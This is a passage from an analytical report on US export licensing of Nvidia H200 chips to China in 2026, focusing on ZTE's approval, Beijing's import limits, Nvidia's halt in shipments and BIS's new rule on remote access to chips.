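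Software added to the problem because developers who build their systems with Nvidia's CUDA would find it difficult to switch to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In July 2025, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock customers in. Lutnick had publicly described much the same strategy that month.

Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. In April 2025 the United States abruptly restricted the H20, and companies that had built their systems around that chip could no longer count on getting more. Economic Daily argued that a temporary relaxation could not repair the distrust this caused. The objection seems fair, because American policy on chips for China had reversed twice in 2025 and companies have to plan data centres several years ahead.

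The security concerns are harder to assess. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Chinese state media suggested that foreign chips could let outsiders spy on users, track the hardware or shut it down. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. Two months later the regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

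Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor, and the accusation suited the Chinese government, which already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry about tracking had some basis, because American lawmakers were promoting the Chip Security Act.

H200s had to pass through the United States for testing and the tariff, which made these suspicions worse. Aaj News reported that the detour raised fears in Beijing that someone could tamper with the chips on the way. There is no evidence of tampering. The procedure solved a legal problem for Washington at home, but a cautious buyer would dislike it.

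New Chinese rules then increased the pressure on officials to refuse. In spring 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees. One set up a system for finding and responding to supply chain risks, and the other dealt with foreign laws that extend into China, according to Baker McKenzie's *China introduces new State Council decrees on supply chain security*. A Reuters source said the rules had prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. The second decree might also make Chinese companies nervous about the American licence terms, which restrict whom they may serve with the chips inside China. There are no reports that Beijing has applied it to those terms.

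China nevertheless had a serious shortage of computing power. Hunnicutt reported that many Chinese AI services had to ration users' access in early 2026, while Chinese factories struggled to make more chips. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found in its comment *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that domestic chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough, particularly for the large companies training their own models. MERICS analyst Wendy Chang called the January approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions.

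Beijing therefore had reasons both to let in some H200s and to limit the number. That may explain its changes of direction between January and May, but so might disagreement between ministries with different priorities. The industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases that were still waiting for the NDRC's conditions.

### The July plan for limited purchases

Qianer Liu of The Information reported on 8 July that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to offset the shortage. Liu cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the preceding weeks that the companies might soon get permission.

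The government had not decided how many chips to allow, but the total could be fewer than 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that each company would have to state how many chips it needed and why. A Chinese embassy spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan, saying only that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent.

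The companies could use the chips only to train models and would have to run the finished models on Chinese processors. They could train on public data but not on sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers. These terms come from the summary in Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026).

The restriction to training makes sense technically, because weaker chips compete better at running models than at training them. China would get help with the task its own chips do worst and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Enforcing the restriction would be harder, because the same chip can do both jobs and a company short of capacity would be tempted to use it for both. But Chinese regulators can count on access to Chinese data centres, which American regulators cannot.

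A Chinese quota of 200,000 chips would be less than a tenth of the more than 2 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by December 2025. Split equally among three companies, it would give each about 67,000, below the reported American limit of 75,000.

Yet this was a large amount of computing power by Chinese standards. For 8-bit calculations, 200,000 H200s provide about as much as 79,000 B300s. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, the imports would add 50% to 125% of the computing power Huawei could produce in all of 2026.

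The report had better support than the claims of Chinese clearance in March. According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), the South China Morning Post's own source said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of chips. Analysts told the newspaper that the plan was a compromise that would ease the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. It was still a plan, and Trivium China declined to treat it as settled until buyers had paid for and received chips.

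ZTE is not among the companies named in the report, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg mentioned it in their accounts of the plan. It was also not one of the four companies with conditional approval in January. These omissions do not show that Beijing had rejected ZTE, since Tencent was also not named in July but received some of the first large deliveries in August.

ZTE would have had a harder case to make than the companies on the list, however. The reported terms would allow it to train its Nebula models on public data, but not to run its AI agents on H200s or sell the chips in servers to customers who wanted to run models. Its equipment carries much of China's telephone traffic, and state-owned aerospace enterprises hold large stakes in its main shareholder. Bloomberg reported in January that Beijing planned to bar critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. If Beijing kept to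 that plan, officials would first have to decide whether ZTE counted as either.

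## The July 2026 approval of ZTE

The US government had already agreed to the sale, whatever the Chinese government decided about ZTE's imports. The main public evidence is a short Reuters report of 14 July 2026, which identified the buyers but did not give the date of the licence, the number of chips or their purpose. Much of what matters about the approval therefore has to be inferred.

### What Reuters found

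Reuters was the first to report that three companies had clearance, in an article carried by The Standard. ZTE Kangxun Telecom and Maginfra, a server maker whose office journalists found empty in November, had permission to buy H200s. Zhuhai Hengqin Yunxiang Zhisheng Network Technology, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Kingsoft, had permission to use AMD chips that rival the H200.

Reuters did not identify the AMD model. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (2026) guessed that it was an MI300X-class chip, but the newer MI325X seems more likely. BIS named the MI325X in its January rule, and it is also the AMD chip in the licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

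Reuters based the story on documents and two people familiar with the matter, but did not describe the documents or say who had written them. The sourcing is still stronger than that of the March report that Beijing had cleared many buyers, which relied on one unnamed source. The November records also support part of the story, because Nvidia had named Maginfra on several of its applications.

ZTE, Maginfra, Kingsoft, Nvidia, AMD and China's commerce ministry did not respond to Reuters, and BIS did not immediately reply. That night the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN relayed the story in *中兴等三家公司获美批准购买英伟达H200芯片* (2026), also without comment from the companies. ZTE had responded through the Hong Kong stock exchange to the December 2025 report about bribery, but that report had knocked more than a tenth off its share price. Permission to buy chips does not oblige ZTE to buy them and probably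 would not, by itself, require an announcement.

### When BIS decided, and how many chips it allowed

The approval could have been months old when Reuters reported it, though Reuters described the three firms as among the latest to receive approval. Nvidia reported its first H200 licence for China in February, so BIS probably cleared Kangxun between February and mid-July. Maginfra appears in the committee's records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, so Nvidia had probably asked to involve Maginfra at least two months before Reuters named it, and ZTE's case may be just as old.

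In December 2025, the Commerce Department was reportedly checking whether the bribery allegations meant that ZTE had broken its 2018 settlement. If BIS cleared Kangxun in February, it had only about two months to answer that question.

The quantity could also be almost anything up to the reported limit of 75,000 or 100,000 chips per buyer. BIS did not give every company the maximum. J News Network lists 75,000 chips for Alibaba but only 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. At $33,750 per chip, including the tariff, an order of BYD's size would cost ZTE $135 million, which ZTE could easily justify for its own research. ZTE would almost certainly need paying customers to justify an order of Alibaba's size.

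### What ZTE could use the chips for

ZTE could use the chips for its own computing, build them into servers for other companies, or run them in its data centres and rent out the computing time.

Tom's Hardware assumed, without citing a source, that the H200s would go into ZTE's data centres. ZTE has its own AI work to run there. The January rule also supports this assumption, because ZTE probably could not pass the chips on to customers unless its licence named them.

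But BIS was willing to license companies that handled chips for others. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese customers could buy through the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn instead of directly from Nvidia. New Matrix, a Chinese company set up 17 months earlier, got permission to assemble H200s into AI computers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes Nvidia's requests to use certain firms to "facilitate" its sales to Chinese companies. A licence for ZTE to build servers would therefore not have been unusual.

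ZTE's business fits this use well. Its server sales are growing fast, and its customers include internet companies, some of which may have received US approval to buy H200s themselves. The licence names Kangxun, but this does not settle the question, because Kangxun may buy for the whole group.

Reuters reported that Kangxun and Maginfra had permission "to purchase" H200s, while the Kingsoft subsidiary could "use" AMD chips. The difference in wording may matter, because an export licence application lists the purchaser and the end user separately, and they can be different companies. Reuters may have taken the distinction from the documents, or its reporters may simply have varied their verbs.

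ZTE seems somewhat more likely to put the chips in servers for customers than to use them only internally, mainly because those servers are where it needs large numbers of AI chips. It is harder to assess whether ZTE plans to rent out computing time. Reuters' sources said some Chinese cloud firms had told clients that they might soon get H200s, but did not say that ZTE was one of them.

Whether ZTE keeps the chips or resells them in servers affects how far anyone could enforce the licence. If the chips stay at ZTE's own sites, the compliance coordinator who reports to BIS can check ZTE's records of where they are. If ZTE sells them in a server, the coordinator can still check the sale but has no right of access to the customer's data centre. BIS would then depend on the customer, which has no settlement with the US government and faces no suspended ban.

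### How a company with ZTE's record could qualify

None of the measures that the United States had taken against ZTE over the years barred the sale in July 2026.

| Possible obstacle | Position in July 2026 | Effect on an H200 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips | In force, with case-by-case review since January | BIS could approve or refuse |
| Entity List | ZTE Corporation and Kangxun off the list since March 2017 | None |
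| Denial order | Suspended until June 2028 | None unless BIS activated it |
| Criminal probation | Over since March 2022 | None |
| Ban on military users | In force | Nvidia had to certify that ZTE was not one |
| FCC and federal purchasing rules | In force | None, because they restrict buying from ZTE |
| Bribery investigation | No public sign of a settlement | None unless BIS found a breach of the 2018 agreement |

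The January rule sets conditions on the chip, American supply, the users and the site, but it does not require the buyer to have a clean record. Officials can consider a buyer's past when they judge an application on its facts, so they could have refused ZTE's because of its record.

ZTE may have found one of the conditions easier to meet than other buyers did. BIS wanted evidence that the purchaser had "adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening", according to its press release, quoted by Nextgov. The United States has required ZTE to maintain such procedures since 2017, so it could probably describe a more elaborate system than an internet company that had never broken export law. But the system may not have worked, since the court's monitor found in 2022 that ZTE's screening software was untested or flawed.

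Nvidia's risk assessment may also have helped. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports the committee's finding that Nvidia and AMD rated the diversion risk "low" in all of their applications. If that includes the application naming Kangxun, Nvidia gave a low rating to a company that had admitted secretly re-exporting American goods for years. Nvidia might have had good reasons, such as the changes at ZTE since 2018. But officials can't use the rating to distinguish between buyers if every buyer gets the same one.

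State-owned aerospace enterprises hold stakes in ZTE's main shareholder, but this did not disqualify ZTE either. BIS cleared Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that some were added only after their approval. If officials could accept those companies as civilian buyers, they were unlikely to reject ZTE over indirect shareholdings.

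BIS has given no public reasons for approving ZTE. It generally has to keep licence applications secret, so its silence here doesn't suggest that it had anything special to hide. The Commerce Department later defended H200 licensing in general, telling reporters in November that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements". Any applicant had to promise to meet those requirements, and the department did not explain in that statement why officials believed ZTE's promises.

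### Whether the approval was justified

The best argument for the approval is that denying ZTE the H200 while allowing sales to similar companies would have punished it again for conduct covered by its 2018 settlement with BIS. BIS decided then that ZTE could keep buying American technology under supervision, and ZTE has since bought from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. Officials who thought ZTE too dangerous to supply could have said so openly by putting it back on the Entity List.

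BIS also has more leverage over ZTE than over a buyer such as ByteDance, because it could activate the suspended ban and take the $400 million in escrow.

The H200 conditions depend on the buyer telling the truth, but ZTE had repeatedly given American officials false information. The licence also names Kangxun, one of the two companies that admitted the violations.

The suspended ban is also a weaker threat than it looks. BIS lifted its last ban on ZTE after about three months, and it took no public action after a judge found in 2022 that the company had committed a felony. ZTE could reasonably expect to negotiate its way out of another ban, particularly while Washington was trying to stay on good terms with Beijing.

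High demand for the chips weakens the commercial case for including ZTE. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about twice as many H200s as the national cap seems to allow. As long as that demand held up, BIS could have refused ZTE without reducing Nvidia's sales, because other buyers would have taken the chips. For the same reason, a refusal would have moved the chips to buyers with better records but would not have reduced China's total computing power.

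That seems a good enough reason to have refused the licence, or at least to have limited ZTE to chips for its own sites, with the coordinator checking them. The licence may contain such a limit. If it doesn't, officials were relying on ZTE to supervise its customers, despite the company's history.

Some critics opposed H200 sales to any Chinese company, not only ZTE. Two days after the Reuters report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even a small number of H200s would help China's AI industry and military, because they are better than Chinese-made chips. By that reasoning, BIS should have refused Alibaba as well. The argument is more convincing for large sales than for small ones.

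### The hearing on the same day

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a bigger budget on 14 July. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), does not mention the H200 or ZTE, but members asked him about chip sales to China. Kessler answered that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to the Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld. They mention the ZTE approval but report no exchange about it at the hearing.

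Quaggin quoted Kessler's assurance of "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents", which presumably covered AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Kessler gave no number.

BIS had approved far more chips than had shipped. Legis1, a news service that follows Congress, valued the approved licences at roughly $10 billion without giving a source. At $27,000 per chip, that would buy about 370,000 H200s. The records published in November show that 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved by 11 May, worth nearly $24 billion at the same price. The $10 billion figure may cover only some of the licences, or it may be too low.

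On either figure, the small number of deliveries is weak evidence of how strict BIS had been, because Beijing had held back most of the imports and the licences remained available if it changed its mind. Kessler also did not rule out approving more sales, according to FDD. His answer accurately described the risk so far, but members who objected to the licences were worried about what would happen once China let the chips in.

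Kessler told the committee that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. The 2018 export control law requires the department to hand over licence information when the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks for it, as Gregory Meeks's office pointed out when Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made such a request. A complete list would have shown members whether BIS had approved ZTE and when, but they could not freely discuss it in public. Four months later, the committee voted to publish licence records.

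### Meeks's charge and the pause in Entity List additions

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, told Kessler that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China" and had weakened safeguards by licensing advanced chips. Meeks had been making this criticism for a year. *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025), published by his office, announced a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in which he and another Democrat objected to officials using chip controls as leverage in trade talks.

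His new evidence was that BIS had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker ChangXin. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

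Washington had also suspended the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension was part of a trade truce that Trump and President Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and was due to last until 9 November 2026. Legis1 expected the pause in new listings to last at least as long. That was a reasonable political forecast, but the suspension did not itself prevent BIS from adding companies by name.

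Meeks's charge seems largely right about the Entity List. The pause in new listings began in the same month as the truce, and two sources said diplomacy was the reason. The charge is harder to apply to ZTE's licence. Nothing public shows that Beijing asked for the licence or gave anything in return, and China had spent much of the year discouraging companies from buying H200s. ZTE did benefit from the pause, since an administration that was not adding new Chinese companies to the list was unlikely to put ZTE back on it.

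Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already listed. In his prepared testimony, he wrote that BIS had raised its penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already twice the 2025 amount. The largest case he described was a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over illegal shipments. Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS’s New Enforcement KPI* (2026) also noted this emphasis on enforcement, which most other coverage of the hearing had overlooked.

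The increase is real, but annual totals depend heavily on a few large cases. ZTE paid $1 billion in 2018, about three times the total BIS imposed in 2025. Fines punish a company after it has broken the rules and work best on companies with business in the United States, while an Entity List listing can stop a shipment to a Chinese company that has not been caught doing anything illegal. More enforcement therefore doesn't make up for leaving 100 suspect companies off the list.

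Kessler also admitted that his investigators had more cases than they could handle. He asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and wanted to increase BIS's enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and its enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. With 25 officials covering the whole world, BIS could hardly have visited H200 sites in China often, even if Beijing had welcomed the visits. The request supports the critics' point that BIS was approving sales on conditions it lacked the staff to check.

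### Loopholes and future rules

Republicans on the committee were also unhappy. Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about guidance from 31 May on a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. He asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had got through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said that companies without a licence for the chips should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called the answer a "frickin' circle" and said BIS should tell the companies plainly that they could not keep the chips.

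Huizenga had the stronger argument in this exchange. A company that has smuggled chips has little reason to report itself, especially if it thinks it can keep them. ZTE corrected its false statements only after BIS put it on the Entity List.

Young Kim, another Republican, asked about front companies that order chips from manufacturers such as TSMC on behalf of Chinese firms. Kessler said that supplying a front company with advanced AI chips "would absolutely be a violation", according to Wang and LaMattina's *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*. Kim was more concerned with whether BIS enforced the rules than with whether they prohibited this. Govly's summary of the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), reports that members also complained about slow licence processing. BIS was therefore under pressure to examine applications more carefully and decide them faster.

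Kessler defended the administration's decision four days earlier to loosen export controls on the United Arab Emirates, which made it easier to send Nvidia chips there. He also said he did not want to replace the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to control access to AI chips worldwide, because he thought it would have held back the global AI industry. But he told the committee to expect "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI".

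## Deliveries, new rules and Nvidia's halt, August to December 2026

China began letting in H200s on a small scale within weeks of Kessler's July testimony. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. These were the first sizeable deliveries to the mainland since President Trump approved the chip eight months earlier. Moon (2026) noted in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that other Chinese companies could follow.

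Ten thousand H200s would be useful to an AI developer, but Meta was already training on up to 16,000 comparable chips in 2024. Each delivery was only 10 to 13 percent of the number of chips the United States reportedly let one company buy.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the rest off the mainland, and regulators directed them to Hong Kong. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the January policy on H200 licences applies there too. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, so a chip can stay there without approval to enter the mainland. Engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing could still use it over a network.

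Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for this plan. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts. If a company with an allowance of 100,000 chips put 10,000 on the mainland and 90,000 in Hong Kong, the Hong Kong chips would draw up to 63 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or ordinary processors. Ten such companies would need up to 630 megawatts. For most buyers, permission to use H200s in Hong Kong was therefore worth much less than permission to import them.

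### The stock in Hong Kong

In August Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s, which it had built largely for Chinese customers. On 6 November Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting to go to the mainland and that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne carried the story as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

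These may be mostly the same chips. The August number is how many Nvidia held and the November number is how many were in Hong Kong, so the Hong Kong stock did not necessarily grow by 100,000 in between.

The November figure of 600,000 H200s is about two-thirds of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government had approved for China by May. In 8-bit computing power, it equals about 237,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or between one and a half and four times what the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to produce in all of 2026. China could have relieved much of its shortage by approving chips that were already at its border, so its refusal seems to have been deliberate rather than the result of slow bureaucracy.

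None of these reports states that ZTE received any H200s. The Financial Times named ByteDance and Tencent, and by November Reuters was reporting that "several major Chinese internet companies" had obtained about 10,000 each. That description does not fit ZTE, which makes network equipment and servers. There is no good reason to assume that ZTE bought any H200s, although it could have bought a small number without attracting attention.

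### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She then said, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

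Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Some coverage went further, such as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), which described the announcement as closing off a loophole in the US ban. But Nvidia could resume shipments as long as it still had its licences.

Kress was speaking as interim chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported on 18 November that Huang had offered to return and that the new board chair had refused.

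The change of leadership matters because Huang had lobbied for H200 sales for months. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News reported that, on the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls.

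A simpler explanation is that Nvidia had little reason to send more H200s, whoever was in charge, if 600,000 were already waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing's restrictions probably made further shipments pointless, while the political trouble in Washington made it a good time to announce the halt. Nothing Kress said directly supports either explanation.

### What does not add up

The $2.4 billion was about half of the $4.6 billion that Nvidia earned from H20s in the quarter that included April 2025, when the United States restricted them. At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. The table compares this with the other reported quantities at the same price.

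| Quantity | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips with US approval by 11 May | 879,868 | $23.8 billion |
| H200s in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| H200s that Nvidia held in August | about 500,000 | $13.5 billion |
| Licensed Hopper sales to China, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by 19 August | about 20,000 | $0.5 billion |

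Nvidia's sales for the quarter were only about a tenth of the value of the approved chips, because Beijing was blocking most imports.

The sales are harder to reconcile with the deliveries. Nine companies would have to receive 10,000 chips each to account for 89,000, and "several" usually means fewer than nine. If it means five, about 39,000 chips are missing from the reports.

Some of the missing chips could be in Hong Kong, sold to a Chinese company but not yet imported. Smaller buyers may also have received unreported shipments. Kress's category, "Hopper data centre products", is broader than the H200 and could include H20s or complete circuit boards, which cost more than the chips on them. Nvidia may also have charged more than $27,000 per chip. If it added the whole 25 percent tariff to that price, $2.4 billion would cover only about 71,000 chips.

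Prices inside China were much higher still. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a university purchase on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would cover about 39,000 chips, which is close to the reported deliveries. But Nvidia probably received far less per chip than the university paid. The same article described a quote for an eight-chip server as roughly triple its level a year earlier, when no H200 could have reached China under the new policy. Chinese prices therefore partly reflect an unlicensed market and are a poor guide to Nvidia's revenue.

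The biggest discrepancy concerns the Hong Kong stock. Kessler described shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong as "trivial" on 14 July, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips must have arrived after that. Nvidia's quarter began less than two weeks later. Even if every chip it sold in the quarter was still in Hong Kong, more than 500,000 of the chips there were missing from its reported sales.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of them. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so moving its own stock to a warehouse does not count. This would also fit the report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s in August.

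But the 25 percent tariff falls due when the chips pass through the United States, before any sale in China. On 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, it would be about $4 billion. If this explanation is right, Nvidia would have had to pay most of that on chips it had not sold and might never be allowed to deliver. It may have been willing to take that risk over the summer, when Beijing seemed to be relaxing its block. Otherwise, either the stock was smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or somebody else had paid for part of it under terms that kept it out of Nvidia's sales.

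Nvidia's sales figure is the most reliable of these numbers because the company reported it to investors. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people. Both may be accurate, but they can't both be counts of chips that Nvidia had already sold.

### The rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies could also get American computing power by renting it from data centres in other countries, which often had better chips than the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on such rentals the day before Kress spoke. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

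Export law had largely not applied to renting chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to own advanced chips in Malaysia, as BIS (2026) had reminded exporters in guidance on 31 May, but it could use the same chips without a licence if someone else owned them.

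The new rule still regulates the chips rather than the rental service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review licence applications case by case. The rule uses the term "SI" chips, for "super intelligence", because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

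The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross it:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

It takes about 300 Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of at least 40,000 each. Both numbers are far smaller than the 75,000 H200s that one Chinese company could reportedly buy for itself.

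The rule adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and balance their workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work over several sites. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. That would help it run finished models but would be much less useful for training a large one, because chips need fast links to exchange results during training.

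Operators also have duties after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Brazil first serves local banks and later sells computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change. Operators already providing that much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rules also cover chips built into foreign-made servers. US rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster note that this exemption does not apply here.

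The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others.

| Requirement | What it covers | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre control | Chips in data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries | Commercial recommender systems |
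| Country control | Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with US headquarters or a US parent, if the exporter files reports |

Social media companies and online retailers use recommender systems to choose which videos or products to show a user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same security threat as advanced AI models. The exception could help ByteDance keep TikTok's recommendations running abroad. But it will be difficult to police, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and only the operator's records would show how the chip was used.

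In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". To address the same problem, the House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

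Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its announcement (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Commerce lost control of the rule because other officials thought the department too lenient, those officials could also question the H200 licences it had granted.

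### How the rule fits with licensing the H200

Licensing H200s for China and restricting rented chips abroad can support each other, though the two policies look contradictory. The January policy still kept Blackwell chips out of China, but that had little effect if a Chinese company could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. By controlling rentals, BIS restored the practical difference between allowing H200s and barring Blackwells.

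The details fit together less well. In January, BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that wanted chips at sites outside China. It did not apply that presumption to rented computing power in November. The result depends heavily on who owns the chips and where they are:

| What a Chinese company wants | How BIS reviews the licence |
|---|---|
| H200s for its own data centre in China, shipped from the United States | Case by case |
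| H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Blackwell chips for its own data centre in China | Presumption of denial |
| Computing power above the threshold from another company's Blackwell chips in Malaysia | Case by case |

On paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a large number of Blackwell chips than of buying even one. This makes some sense because an operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while a chip in a Shenzhen data centre is hard to take back. But training a model takes weeks or months, and cutting off the customer afterwards does not recover the model. How strict the rule is will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

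Chinese developers faced limits on renting chips abroad just as Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and Beijing withheld import approval for those in Hong Kong. If BIS refuses many of the new licences, Chinese companies will have a stronger reason to press Beijing to let the Hong Kong stock in.

### Whether the licences still count

The November rule does not appear to cancel the H200 licences. In its summary, BIS lists new controls on data centres and on the five countries, tighter checks on who designs advanced chips, and the formal repeal of the Biden-era diffusion rule. The summary does not mention revoking existing licences or ending the case-by-case review of H200 exports to China. Kress did not suggest that the government had withdrawn permission either. ZTE Kangxun was therefore probably still a licensed buyer after the halt.

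Export licences normally last four years, but BIS can set a shorter period and can suspend or revoke a licence at any time. A licence issued in the first half of 2026 would normally run until 2030. The suspended ban on ZTE expires in June 2028, so Kangxun could still have permission to receive H200s after the US has lost its strongest threat against ZTE for misusing them.

The rule's data-centre control applies "wherever located", which, read literally, includes a Chinese company's own site in Shenzhen. A buyer whose licence already covers that use presumably does not need a second one. It is less clear whether ZTE would need another licence if it received H200s for its own research and later rented them to other Chinese companies, because the rule treats some changes of use as transfers that need a licence. Such a change would be risky in any case, because the January policy would already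 have required ZTE to name its intended cloud customers.

For the moment, Kangxun's permission had little practical value, because Nvidia held the licence and Kangxun could not make Nvidia ship. Buying through Lenovo or Foxconn would not help much, since those distributors also depended on Nvidia's licence and supplies. The remaining possibility was the stock in Hong Kong, which under US law had already been exported to China, so Kress's words may not have ruled out deliveries from there. ZTE would still need the seller's agreement and, to use the chips on the mainland, Beijing's approval.

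Kress's announcement covered only Nvidia. AMD obtains its own licences, and the Kingsoft subsidiary that Reuters named alongside ZTE in July had clearance to buy AMD's chips, not Nvidia's. The announcement therefore did not stop that sale or show whether AMD was still shipping to China.

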